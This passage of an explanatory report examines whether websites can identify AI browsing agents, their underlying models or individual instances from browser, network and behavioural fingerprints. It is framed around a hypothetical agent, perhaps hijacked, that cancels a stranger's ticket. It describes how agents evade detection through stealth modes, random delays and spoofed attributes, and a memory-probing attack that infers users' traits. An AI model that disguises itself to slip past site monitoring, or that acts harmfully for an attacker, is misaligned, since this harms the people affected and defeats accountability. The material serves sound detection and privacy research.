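The lower figures for local agents reflect the experiment more than the agents. Claude had two fingerprints because its runs were split evenly between two computers. Most local agents showed the fingerprint of the machine they ran on, although Skyvern replaced some of the values with its own. If the researchers had used a hundred different laptops, the chance of a match would have been far lower, but the fingerprint would have identified the laptop, not the agent.

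The typing data can be reread in the same way. Wang and colleagues report how much the timings varied within a typical session, along with a 95% confidence interval for the average over all sessions. The width of that interval depends on how much sessions differ from one another, so it is possible to work backwards:

spread between sessions ≈ half the interval's width × √(number of sessions) / 1.96

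This assumes that the interval counts each session once, with 1,000 sessions for each agent and 546 for people. The results are rough, in milliseconds:

| Visitor and measure | Average | Spread within a session | Spread between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, time a key stays down | 66.6 | 34.5 | 0.6 |
| Manus, time a key stays down | 52.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Skyvern, pause between keys | 9.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
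| Browser Use, pause between keys | 5.3 | 0.2 | 5 |
| People, pause between keys | 120.4 | 78.7 | 65 |

People's average pauses differed by about 65 milliseconds from session to session, presumably in large part because some students type faster than others. The averages for ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Skyvern hardly differed between sessions, so they are of little use for telling one session from another.

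Browser Use is an exception because its pauses were extremely regular within a session but varied widely between sessions. The host computer is a more likely cause than a personal typing rhythm, although such a rhythm would produce the same pattern. The program's code specifies a pause of 18 milliseconds and a key press of 1 millisecond, but the researchers measured 5.3 and 10.2 milliseconds. They think the browser queues key events while it draws the page and then processes them in bursts. The size of this effect would depend on the computer, and Browser Use ran on three of them. If this effect is the cause, most of the spread should disappear among sessions from the same computer. Differences between the tasks could also contribute.

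Kang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limits that MARK will classify two agents as the same system if they have identical backend systems and make decisions in the same way. They were thinking of different products, but two instances of the same release fit this description exactly.

### What a perfect score allows

A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a sizeable error rate. If the true error rate is *e* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

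*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Kang and colleagues had 30 runs of each agent, so their classifier's true miss rate for Gemini, for example, could be as high as 9.5%. Wang and colleagues tested on about 200 runs of each agent, which lowers the limit to 1.5%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, such as offering agents a simpler version of a site's pages, but probably not for banning customers because of a match.

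These limits also assume that the trials are a fair sample of the visits a site would receive. Thirty runs with the same instructions and software version are more like 30 photographs of one person than of 30 people. In the extreme case, where errors depend entirely on the host computer, each computer counts as a single trial. A perfect result for a local agent tested on three computers would then be compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. The true rate is probably well below that, but runs on three computers can't show how far below.

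Both tests were also closed-set, so the published scores leave out the errors that unknown agents would cause on the open web.

### When the classifier learns the test machine

A classifier can learn about the researchers' equipment, as one error in the experiment by Wang and colleagues shows. The team ran Atlas only on the MacBook, where Atlas, Browser Use and Claude all had the same browser fingerprint. All 1,000 Atlas runs therefore showed this fingerprint, compared with about 500 of Claude's. Because the researchers ran Atlas most often on that laptop, the classifier learned that the fingerprint usually meant Atlas, and it mislabeled runs of Browser Use and Claude on the same machine as Atlas.

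The researchers noticed the effect because it lowered the score. If they had run each product on its own computer, the browser fingerprints would have separated the products perfectly, and the result would have looked like a success.

Something similar may have happened with the human visitors in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them use one author's laptop. The classifier recognised people from TLS features with an F1 of 0.966, but it may have been partly recognising the laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the source of a visit, the score fell to 0.836. AutoGen's score from HTTP headers fell further, from 0.983 to 0.652. Behaviour still separated every class perfectly, which is somewhat reassuring, but the host still influences how quickly an agent acts even when network features are removed.

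Research on human biometrics suggests how large such effects can be. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) collected touchscreen gestures from 515 people over 31 days and measured how test design choices changed the equal error rate.

| Choice in the human test | Change in equal error rate | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing different phone models | 3.2 to 5.8 points | Running products on different hosts |
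| Picking training data at random from the whole period | 3.8 points | Training and testing on runs from the same weeks |
| Including the attacker's data in training | 2.55 points | Testing only on agents the classifier already knows |

In one common setup, the combined difference was 8.9 points. Georgiev and colleagues reviewed 30 earlier studies and found at least one such flaw in each. The figures don't transfer directly to agents. But researchers in that field were still making these errors after a decade of practice, and the agent experiments are among the first of their kind.

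### How long a site has to watch

A site gets browser and network fingerprints almost immediately. Fayolle and colleagues achieved an F1 score of 0.931 using the browser attributes that a script can read once the page loads.

Classifying agents by their behaviour takes longer. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on the first 5 seconds of behaviour, the first 10 seconds, and so on up to three minutes. With behaviour alone, performance levelled off after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. With browser attributes added, it levelled off after about one minute. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, all the features together gave an F1 of just over 0.60 after three requests, mostly because of the network features.

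A site that wants to block an unwanted product therefore has to act early on weak evidence or wait until the visit is nearly over. This matters less to investigators, who work from complete logs. But the agent that cancelled the stranger's ticket filled in the form in under two seconds. Unless it spent time on other pages first, it left less behaviour to analyse than the shortest window in these tests contained.

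### How quickly the fingerprints changed

Most of the products kept the same browser fingerprints while Wang and colleagues were collecting data. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, which showed several fingerprints over time, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had changed the system. Some of its seven fingerprints may therefore reflect when a session ran, which would make them even less useful for telling apart sessions that run at the same time. Fayolle and colleagues also saw several tools change noticeably within four months.

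Nobody trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on a later one. Kang and colleagues list this among the limits of their work and expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Comparing the three studies is a crude substitute for such a test, and the results are discouraging.

| Product name | Earlier measurement | Measurement by Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28 ciphers offered in all 65 visits (Fayolle and colleagues) | 15 ciphers offered in about 98% of connections |
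| Skyvern | Types up to 20 characters with 10-millisecond pauses (Wang and colleagues) | Enters text without pressing keys |
| Claude | Fills fields by program unless told to type (Wang and colleagues) | Types every character |

A site that had stored any of the earlier fingerprints would have failed to recognise the agent that Kang and colleagues tested under the same name. This doesn't prove that each product changed, because the two Claude agents were different software (a Chrome extension and a developer tool) and the ChatGPT agents may have been different too. But an agent's operator can choose among such versions, so a site that looks for "Claude" needs a separate template for each harness and must keep them all up to date.

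### The missing test of individual instances

No published experiment seems to have enrolled individual agent instances and tried to recognise them on a later visit. The closest work is a proposal, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which defines a behavioural fingerprint for one named agent over a period such as 30 days. Its invented example combines a response time of 220 milliseconds, a refusal rate of 3% and an average trade of $5,000. The fingerprint is meant to check whether an agent still behaves as documented, so this agent would be flagged for inspection if its documentation specified responses within 200 milliseconds. The example doesn't test whether a second copy of the agent would have different values, and a website could hardly measure an agent's refusal rate across all its work.

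Wang and colleagues have released the full event logs of all their runs, which would support a modest first test. Each session could be cut in half to see whether a program can pair the halves better than chance among sessions of the same product, on the same computer and in the same task. If it can't, there is little hope of recognising an instance after a day or a week. Successful matches might still be due to something temporary, such as a slow connection, so the next step would be to save some sessions, reopen them later on another machine, and repeat the test.

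## Experiments that identify the model behind an agent

Most of the traits that separate agent products come from the harness, so they reveal little about the language model that chooses the actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) isolated the model's contribution by running 14 models in the same harness. They wanted to know whether a website could identify the model controlling an agent, because an attacker who knows the model can pick tricks known to work on it.

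### Fourteen models in one harness

The harness, MidScene.js, sends the model a screenshot of the page and carries out the model's replies in a headless Chromium browser. Five of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran on commercial servers. The other nine were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves.

Each model attempted 1,050 tasks once. The tasks came from two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia (2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES) and two sets of shopping requests on Amazon (WebShop and DeepShop). Every session started with a fresh browser and the same window size, so cookies and screen sizes could not identify the model.

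A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and page changes, with the time of each. The researchers used this record to calculate 41 features, such as the average time between clicks, the share of clicks that landed on links, and how far the agent scrolled down a page before leaving it. They left out IP addresses, headers and browser attributes. Their best classifier was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on half of the tasks and tested it on a quarter.

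| Task set | Macro F1 | Lowest score for a model | Highest score for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.794 | 0.637 (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.961 (Seed-2.0-Lite) |
| FRAMES | 0.753 | 0.527 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.974 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| WebShop | 0.742 | 0.454 (GLM-4.6V-Flash) | 0.934 (Seed-2.0-Lite) |
| DeepShop | 0.726 | 0.576 (Gemma-4-26B) | 0.877 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

Guessing would score about 0.07, so the models clearly behave differently. But the paper's headline figure of 96% is for one model on one task set. The averages are well below the near-perfect scores of the product classifiers, so agents are much harder to tell apart when they share a harness.

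The most useful features on 2WikiMultiHopQA were the variation in the gaps between events, the time between clicks, and the time before the agent's first action. These timings depend on how long the model deliberates, but also on the speed of the machine it runs on, so the classifier may have partly learned a trait of the server.

Across all 14 models, the researchers found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy and how easily the classifier recognised it. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly, and the classifier recognised it with an F1 score of 0.69. The score was 0.90 for UI-TARS, a small model specialised in operating interfaces, which answered fewer than 3% correctly.

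A site also has to observe an agent for a while to identify its model. Given only the first 10 events of a session, the classifier averaged a macro F1 of 0.27. This rose to 0.56 after 50 events and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 it reached on complete sessions. Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a long query reaches 50 quickly, but one that fills in a cancellation form programmatically and leaves may produce only a handful. The researchers trained this classifier on whole sessions, so one trained on short visits might do somewhat better.

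### Distinctiveness with more candidates

Lugoloobi and colleagues also retrained the classifier with different numbers of candidate models, averaging the results over five repetitions.

| Candidate models | Score from guessing | Macro F1, 2WikiMultiHopQA | Macro F1, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.968 | 0.963 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.919 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.851 | 0.807 |
| 14 | 0.071 | 0.779 | 0.735 |

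On the Wikipedia task, scores fell by about 5 points when the number of models rose from two to four, and by about 7 when it rose from four to eight. They fell by another 7 from eight to 14, although that step did not quite double the number. The open web has far more than 14 models, counting versions, so a site should expect lower scores than these.

Related models were sometimes especially hard to separate. On FRAMES, the two Qwen3-VL models scored 0.80 and 0.81, but treating them as one family raised the score to 0.95, so many of the errors must have been confusions between the two. This did not hold for every family, and the two Qwen3.5 models behaved quite differently from each other. Still, the Qwen3-VL models differ in size and architecture, whereas two users' copies of the same model don't differ at all.

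### Permanence under changed conditions

The experiment doesn't show how long a model's fingerprint lasts, because the researchers gathered the main data in about three days and did not repeat the collection, which would have cost too much. They did test the other part of permanence, which is how changing the conditions between training and testing affects identification. In the table, an inference engine is the server software that runs the model.

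| What changed | Models | Score from guessing | Macro F1 without the change | Macro F1 after the change | Macro F1 when training included both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, on the same site | 14 | 0.07 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | – |
| Harness | 6 | 0.17 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Inference engine | 3 | 0.33 | – | 0.83–0.84 | 0.94–0.97 |

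The rows involve different numbers of models, so the last row looks better than it should next to the others.

The classifier's average score fell by between a quarter and almost half on a new set of tasks on the same website, and in some cases it failed almost completely. Qwen3.5-27B was the easiest model to recognise on FRAMES, with a score of 0.97, but its score there was only 0.02 when the researchers trained the classifier on the other set of Wikipedia questions. UI-TARS, by contrast, scored between 0.71 and 0.83 in all four tests of this kind. A fingerprint that is very distinctive under one set of conditions can evidently be useless under another. The researchers ran each task only once per model, so a change in the server between the two batches of runs may also have affected the result for Qwen3.5-27B.

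Fingerprints learned in one harness did not identify models in another. The researchers ran six models in both MidScene.js and Browser Use, then trained a classifier on one harness and tested it on the other. On the Wikipedia task, the scores were 0.099 and 0.104, both below chance. The harness determines which actions are available and how the agent carries them out, and the model only chooses among them.

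The inference engine had much less effect. Three models ran in Browser Use under both vLLM and SGLang, two common engines, and a classifier trained on data from one engine scored 0.83 to 0.84 on data from the other. It scored 0.80 to 0.85 with timing features alone, and 0.70 to 0.73 with only the content of the actions, such as click positions and types of key. So the timing patterns do not come only from the inference engine. But the researchers did not vary the type of graphics processor or the location of the servers, and either could alter the delays between actions.

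### Why pooled training amounts to re-enrolment

When the researchers trained the classifier on both tasks or both harnesses, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The classifier may have found a deeper trait that survives the change, but a simpler explanation is that its decision trees separate the harnesses and then apply different rules to each. In that case, the classifier has two templates for Claude, one per harness, and they need not resemble each other.

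The results for new websites support the simpler explanation. A classifier trained on both sets of Wikipedia questions should have had a good chance of learning any trait that persists across tasks, but it scored 0.30 on Amazon.

A model's fingerprint is not permanent, because it changes with the task, the harness and the design of the site's pages. A site can still identify the model by keeping a separate record for each setting, but it has to enrol the model again whenever the setting is new.

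Training a classifier to identify the model behind an agent takes little time, data or money. Fitting it takes about three seconds, and fewer than a third of the training sessions, or about 50 per model for most task sets, were enough to approach peak accuracy. The researchers spent $2,890 on the five commercial models, or roughly 55 cents per session. Anyone can rent a model, run it on their own site and label the results to get training data.

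A site can't do the same for an individual instance, because it can't get 50 labelled sessions of a stranger's agent on demand after the agent's task or harness has changed. It has to wait for the instance to return, and then it needs another identifier, such as a login or a cookie, to know whose session it is labelling.

### Random delays and standard instructions

Lugoloobi and colleagues tried two ways of hiding the model. The first was to insert random delays between the agent's actions. The classifier relied heavily on timing, so its score fell sharply, and it fell further with longer delays. After they retrained it on sessions with delays, it regained most of its accuracy. The retrained classifier gave more weight to where the agent clicked and which keys it pressed.

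In the second, they told four open-weight models to follow the same procedure when shopping on Amazon: make one short search, look at the results in order, check the requirements, avoid going back, and stop once the best product is in the cart. Guessing among the four models would score 0.25.

| Instructions in the training sessions | Tested on original instructions | Tested on standard procedure |
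|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.917 | 0.443 |
| Standard procedure | – | 0.955 |
| Half of each | 0.889 | 0.910 |

When the models were told to act alike, the retrained classifier separated them slightly better than before, perhaps because the shared procedure reduced variation between sessions of the same model.

Both defences work only until the site adapts, so the model's fingerprint is fairly hard to remove permanently. But a site that relies on stored fingerprints will fail to recognise an agent whose operator has changed its instructions since they were recorded.

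### Models that the classifier has never seen

The tests so far were closed-set. To imitate the open web, the researchers left one model out of training at a time and checked whether the classifier's output revealed that that model was unknown. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen session by the unknown model as less familiar than a randomly chosen session by a known one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

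Most models exceeded an AUROC of 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the familiarity scores of known and unknown models follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to high equal error rates, about 43% at 0.60 and about 24% at 0.84.

The classifier did worse than chance at detecting Seed-2.0-Lite as an unknown model on three of the four task sets, with an AUROC as low as 0.38, even though Seed was among the easiest models to recognise once enrolled. When the classifier had not been trained on Seed, it tended to rate Seed's sessions as more familiar than those of models it had been trained on. A site using that classifier would therefore tend to mistake Seed for another model. High closed-set accuracy does not show that a classifier will avoid false matches with new models, which are released constantly.

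### Many instances of one model

Even a perfect model classifier would leave many candidates for an agent's identity. Knowing which of 14 equally common models an agent uses gives at most log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, of information. That would narrow 10 million agents to about 700,000.

Suppose, more realistically, that the harness is known to be Browser Use, and that 1,000 Browser Use sessions, divided equally among six models, were running when somebody cancelled the stranger's ticket. A classifier that is right 80% of the time for each model, with its errors spread evenly, labels the visitor as Claude. There is now an 80% chance that the culprit is among the roughly 167 Claude sessions, so the probability for each of them rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. That is a useful lead if the staff have other evidence, such as an IP address, but it would be a poor reason to accuse anybody.

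Observers elsewhere on the network have the same difficulty. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unauthorised agents on their computers, cites a benchmark result of 97.7% balanced accuracy (the share of correct identifications for each model, averaged across models) for identifying models from encrypted traffic, but notes that such methods give "no attribution to a process or a user".

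The model behind an instance can change, so it is not a permanent property of that instance. If a user reopens a saved session and picks a different model from the menu, the memory, task and account stay the same, but the model's fingerprint changes. A site that relied on this fingerprint to recognize the instance would wrongly reject it.

### Traces of the user

In the shopping experiment, changing the instructions altered the agents' behaviour enough to halve the classifier's score. Users also give their agents different instructions, and many agents keep memories of past conversations. Agents with the same model and harness might therefore behave differently for different people, which could leave traces more specific to each user.

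An agent's behaviour can reveal personal details about its user to a website. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, along with emails or chats that contained irrelevant personal details. For example, an agent looking for glucose test strips might be told that its user was recently divorced. In 1,080 runs, the agents revealed such details through clicks, filters and scrolling (for instance, by opening a product labelled "Divorce Party") about five times as often as through the text they typed.

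The count probably overstates what a shop could learn. Roh and colleagues gave a language model a list of the irrelevant details and had it check each action for signs of them. A shop has no such list and would have to guess whether a click on party supplies meant anything. The details also came with the task, so an agent might not reveal them again when its user later asks for something else.

Memory should give a steadier signal, because the agent carries it from one task to another. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, developed a method for working out what an agent remembers about its user:

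1. The attacker makes an ordinary request that leaves something open, such as a restaurant recommendation with no mention of diet.
2. If the agent suggests vegetarian restaurants, the attacker forms the hypothesis that its user is vegetarian.
3. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the choice was a one-off.
4. The attacker then sets a different task, such as arranging catering, again without mentioning diet.
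5. If the agent chooses vegetarian food again, the hypothesis stands. If it orders a meat-heavy menu, the attacker drops the hypothesis.

The method scored more than six times as high as the best rival attack at recovering what the agents remembered. It also worked on OpenClaw, a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a small test of permanence, and they show that remembered facts can influence an agent's choices across tasks. This is the best evidence so far for a trait that could persist in an individual instance.

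However, the attacker must be able to give the agent several tasks in a row, and an airline's website normally receives only the booking the user asked for. The airline might notice that an agent always selects the vegetarian meal, but the agents of many other passengers do the same. Li and colleagues tried to recover facts about the user and did not test whether those facts could distinguish one agent from many others.

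*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much personal information an agent's behaviour contains. The researchers studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people can only watch. Each agent links publicly to its owner's Twitter account, which gave the researchers 10,659 agent-owner pairs. They compared the agent's posts with the owner's tweets on 43 features, including topics, mood, word length and use of capitals.

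Agents resembled their owners, with significant correlations on 37 of the 43 features, but the correlations were very weak (median 0.067, maximum 0.174). On an overall similarity measure where identical texts score 1, agents scored 0.288 with their own owners and 0.205 with random ones. The tweets were a noisy measure because the researchers collected at most ten per owner. They cite an earlier estimate that even one person's writing style correlates at only about 0.10 to 0.15 between platforms.

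By a rough estimate, such correlations would narrow a search very little. Two bell-shaped variables with correlation *r* share −½ log₂(1 − *r*²) bits of information. At *r* = 0.067 that is 0.003 bits, so 43 independent features of that strength would give about 0.14 bits. Even if every feature were as strong as the strongest, the total would be just under one bit, while finding one owner among 10,659 takes 13.4 bits. The real features are neither bell-shaped nor independent, so these figures are approximate, but the gap is very large.

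This estimate concerns the match between an agent and its owner. To recognise a returning agent, a site would need to compare the agent's new posts with its earlier ones, and these may be much more alike than the agent's posts and its owner's tweets. The Moltbook data might allow this test, but only for the network's first week. Writing also gives an agent much more room for personality than booking a flight does.

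### What an eavesdropper can learn about the user

Observers who see a person's traffic over a longer period can learn more. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) considered an eavesdropper on the encrypted connection between a user and various specialised agents. The eavesdropper can't read the messages but can see the size and timing of the packets. For example, an agent that draws diagrams sends nothing for a long time while it waits for another service, and one that generates images ends with a large burst of data.

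From these patterns, a classifier identified which of 50 agents a person was using with a macro F1 of 0.866. The researchers then used the mix of agents to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups the person belonged to. For simulated users in jobs with high exposure to AI, the right group was among the top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Across all occupations it was 58.9%, and for 49 real participants it was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time if the groups were equally large.

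The revealing trait here is which agents a user chooses. A doctor uses a diagnosis agent and a programmer uses a debugging agent, but the diagnosis agent may behave the same way for every doctor. A website can observe only the agent that visits it, so it can't build a profile from the user's choice of agents.

*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines the websites that an agent visits on its user's behalf. Research agents typically contact 70 to 140 domains to answer a single question, and an internet provider can see which ones. The researchers took profiles of fictional people from an existing dataset, which lists 32 traits for each, such as age, religion and employment. They had an agent answer questions that each person might ask during a week. After three sessions, a language model could infer 6 to 10 traits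 fairly accurately for most of these people. After seven sessions, the typical number was 12 to 14, and the highest was 19.

Information accumulates from one session to the next because the user's circumstances stay the same, whereas it would never accumulate for identical copies. The exact figures call for some caution, because the researchers deliberately wrote five of each person's traits into the questions, and real people may mention their circumstances less often. Some traits are also easy to guess. Health insurance had the highest score, 0.98, but assuming that everyone is insured might score nearly as well.

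An internet provider already knows which customer is behind a connection, so both of these attacks only add details about a user the observer has already identified. The airline's staff would instead have to identify one person from a few details, using only their own site's records.

Like browsing habits, such traces point to the user rather than the agent, which could mislead the staff. If an attacker had hijacked the agent, its memory and habits would still be its owner's, so the trace would lead the staff to the owner, who is also a victim.

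## Randomised and spoofed fingerprints

Most of the agents in these experiments showed whatever fingerprint their software and hosts gave them. An operator can also change the fingerprint deliberately, for example by having the browser report a false screen size or time zone. Some privacy browsers add random noise to the fingerprint to protect their users. The random delays and standardised instructions in the model experiments were also deliberate changes.

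### Four cases

It is easy to confuse four situations that lead to different mistakes about the cancelled ticket.

| Situation | Biometric error | Likely mistake by the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents share one fingerprint | False match | They blame another customer of the same product |
| One agent changes its fingerprint between sessions | False non-match | They take a returning culprit for a newcomer and blame nobody |
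| An agent poses as a person | False match with "human", and a false non-match with the agent's own record | They miss the agent and may blame the person whose browser it used |
| An agent poses as another agent | False match with the copied agent, and a false non-match with the real one | They blame the copied agent's user and miss the culprit |

Agents can share a fingerprint, as the Manus runs did, without anyone falsifying it. An agent that works in its user's own Chrome may also pass for a person without anyone disguising it.

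A site that becomes more tolerant of changed fingerprints will also confuse more visitors with one another. Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Server-side Commercial Fingerprinting*, tested this on Fingerprint Pro, a commercial service that gives each visitor an identifier and tries to keep it when some attributes change. They made 2,000 visits, each with a different synthetic fingerprint, half for Chrome on Macs and half for Chrome on Windows. Only 66.7% of the Mac fingerprints and 76.2% of the Windows ones got an identifier that no other fingerprint received. The researchers generated the fingerprints from statistics about real browsers, so these shares are only a rough guide to how often the service confuses real visitors.

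### Stealth modes

Several agents come with a stealth mode meant to make them harder to detect. Fayolle and colleagues tested three such modes against nine defences, including CAPTCHAs, Cloudflare's free tools and two combinations of defences. Crawl4AI, in the table, is an open-source crawler that uses a language model to extract content from pages.

| Agent and mode | Defences passed, out of nine |
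|---|---|
| Crawl4AI, ordinary | 5 |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | 4 |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected browser" | 6 |
| Browser Use in the cloud, ordinary | 6 or 7, depending on the model |
| Browser Use in the cloud, stealth | 4 |
| OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |

Two of the three modes did worse than the ordinary version and one did slightly better. This fits the researchers' conclusion that stealth measures often make detection easier, although three modes are a small sample.

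Crawl4AI's stealth mode introduced a contradiction, because the HTTP header gave an older browser version than another part of the same browser did. The mode also falsely reported which website the visitor had come from and gave a nonstandard value for the notification permission. Each change made the browser look less like one a person would use.

Browser Use's stealth mode seems to have failed for a different reason. About 98% of its visits came from data-centre addresses that a reputation service had flagged as abusive, compared with 2% for the ordinary cloud version. The researchers could not tell whether a configuration mistake caused this. They found no notable difference between the two modes' browser attributes, so this case is poor evidence about altered fingerprints.

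Both agents that passed everything already had a real browser and a reputable address, so they had little to disguise, although OpenClaw's source code mentions reducing the signs of automation.

Stealth modes introduce oddities that help a site recognise the stealth software. Crawl4AI takes its stealth features from outside open-source projects, so other programs that use those projects may show the same oddities.

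### Skyvern's replaced attributes

Skyvern changes some of its attributes by default. Wang and colleagues could see which ones because they ran four other agents on the same MacBook.

| Attribute | Other agents on the MacBook | Skyvern on the MacBook |
|---|---|---|
| Screen size | 1440 × 900 | 1920 × 1080 |
| Time zone | Los Angeles | New York |
| High dynamic range (HDR) display | Yes | No |
| Colour range | P3 | sRGB |
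| Plugins | Default PDF plugins | None |

Skyvern reported the same replacement values on the Linux desktop, so they probably come from its own configuration. It left other attributes unchanged, including the operating system name and font measurements.

These replacements made Skyvern easier to recognise but its instances harder to tell apart. No other product in the study had the same fingerprint, but two computers with different screens and plugins looked more alike once Skyvern had replaced those values. All agents running that version would presumably report New York time, wherever they were installed.

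A site could also compare the time zone with the visitor's IP address. If a Skyvern user connected from home in California, the IP address would point to the West Coast and the time zone to the East Coast.

### Detecting inconsistent fingerprints

In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such conflicts on a much larger scale. In late 2023 they bought traffic from 20 services that sell fake visits, which dishonest publishers can use to inflate their advertising income. They gave each service its own web address so they could tell which service sent each of the 507,080 requests. The traffic came from conventional bots, so the detection rates may not apply to AI agents.

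Many of the bots had inconsistent fingerprints. Visitors that identified themselves as iPhones reported 83 different screen sizes, but real iPhones have only 12. One service that advertised European visitors sent 99.83% of its requests from European IP addresses, but only 56% of its requests had a European time zone.

The researchers turned these conflicts into two kinds of rule. Spatial rules flag attributes that cannot belong together in a single visit. Temporal rules flag an attribute that should never change, such as the number of processor cores, but differs between visits with the same cookie. They also flag several time zones behind one IP address. The researchers then measured how much the rules added to two commercial bot detectors.

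| Method | Bots detected with DataDome | Bots detected with BotD |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 55.44% | 47.07% |
| With temporal rules | 56.53% | 48.09% |
| With spatial rules | 76.04% | 70.33% |
| With both | 76.88% | 70.86% |

The rules caught nearly half of the bots that each detector had missed. They also flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from students, probably because some students were trying out tools that change the browser's name. The rules worked almost as well on the fifth of bot requests that the researchers had set aside for testing, but those requests apparently came from the same 20 services, and a new service might produce different or fewer conflicts.

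A site can apply such rules only to values it can read. Luo, Ritter and colleagues found that several commercial services receive some attributes as hashes, which are short codes computed from the original data. A service can't tell from a hash whether the original data conflicts with anything else.

### Why an inconsistency does not identify the instance

Suppose the staff find that the visitor who cancelled the ticket claimed to be an iPhone but reported a screen size that no iPhone has. A real iPhone would almost never produce this mismatch, so it is very strong evidence that something altered the fingerprint. But if 1,000 copies of an agent use the same stealth plugin, they are all equally likely to show the mismatch, so it gives the staff no reason to suspect one copy more than another.

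A false value could identify an instance if each copy chose its own and kept it. The 83 screen sizes would then provide up to log₂ 83, or about 6.4 bits, of identifying information. But the bots don't seem to have kept their values. Requests that carry the same cookie should come from a single device, yet Venugopalan and colleagues found many different system types among the requests with the most common cookie.

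They noticed these changes in the fingerprint only because the cookie had already linked the visits to one device. If the bot had deleted its cookie and changed its address, the temporal rules would have had nothing to compare.

Venugopalan and colleagues also distinguish detecting bots from tracking visitors. Changing any attribute makes a visitor harder to track, but it doesn't necessarily help a bot pass for a person, because the other attributes may still reveal that it's a bot.

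### Noise from privacy browsers

Brave, a browser designed for privacy, alters its fingerprint on purpose. Brave's *Fingerprinting defenses 2.0* describes the method:

1. Each time the browser starts, it creates a secret random token.
2. It combines the token with the domain name of each site the user visits, which gives a separate random seed for each site.
3. It uses the seed to make small changes to outputs such as canvas images and processed sound.

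Brave gives a site the same values throughout a session, but different ones after a restart. (*SoK* describes them as changing with every page load, which contradicts Brave's own account.) Firefox also randomises canvas output, and Safari does so in private mode. Chrome and Edge do not, so agents running in them show no such noise unless their operators add it.

A site that requires an exact match will lose track of Brave at every restart, but a tolerant matcher might not. The simple matcher from the French study accepts two fingerprints as a match if no more than 30 of 262 attributes differ, and fingerprints from the same browser differed in about 13 on average. If noise changed all nine canvas, graphics and sound attributes that the script collected, the average would rise to at most about 22, still within the limit. However, the site would lose the information in the canvas, its most distinctive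 attribute.

Researchers could in principle remove some of this noise. By default, Brave derives the altered values from the true ones, and it expects that a determined attacker could get around this. Its maximum setting returns purely random values, so no one can recover the true ones from them.

Averaging can reduce the default noise, but only across many sessions, because the seed stays the same within each one. Suppose the true value of a measurement is 100 and each session adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 4. Measuring it 50 times in one session gives the same wrong answer 50 times, whereas the average over 16 sessions has a standard deviation of 4/√16 = 1. But the site would need to know that all 16 sessions came from the same browser, which is what it was trying to find out. Researchers who label their own sessions could average them, though they would recover the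 same true value for every copy on identical servers.

Fingerprinting scripts on real websites do try to get around browser defences, as Luo, Ritter and colleagues (2025) documented.

Strict rules against altered fingerprints also flag people who only want privacy. In tests by Venugopalan and colleagues, the rules flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location, because the time zone didn't match the IP address. Brave broke several temporal rules because it kept its cookies while changing the memory and number of processor cores it reported. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false alarms.

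### Replayed fingerprints and fresh challenges

To pose as a particular agent, an attacker needs to know or guess its fingerprint. Andriamilanto and colleagues cite an experiment on 30,000 fingerprints from the French data in which an attacker tried the four most common ones. These matched only 0.21% of users, even though the matcher tolerated some differences. Guessing would be far easier with a product such as Manus, because nearly all of its runs had the same fingerprint.

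If the fingerprint is less common, an attacker can steal it by luring the victim to a page that records it. The attacker then submits the recording to the real site, which is called a replay attack. Andriamilanto and colleagues describe a defence that asks for a fresh graphics rendering at each login:

1. The site sends the browser new instructions for drawing a canvas, such as different text, colours and curves.
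2. The browser draws the image with its own software and hardware and sends back the result.
3. The site checks the result against what the enrolled browser should produce.

A recording made last week fails because it answers last week's instructions.

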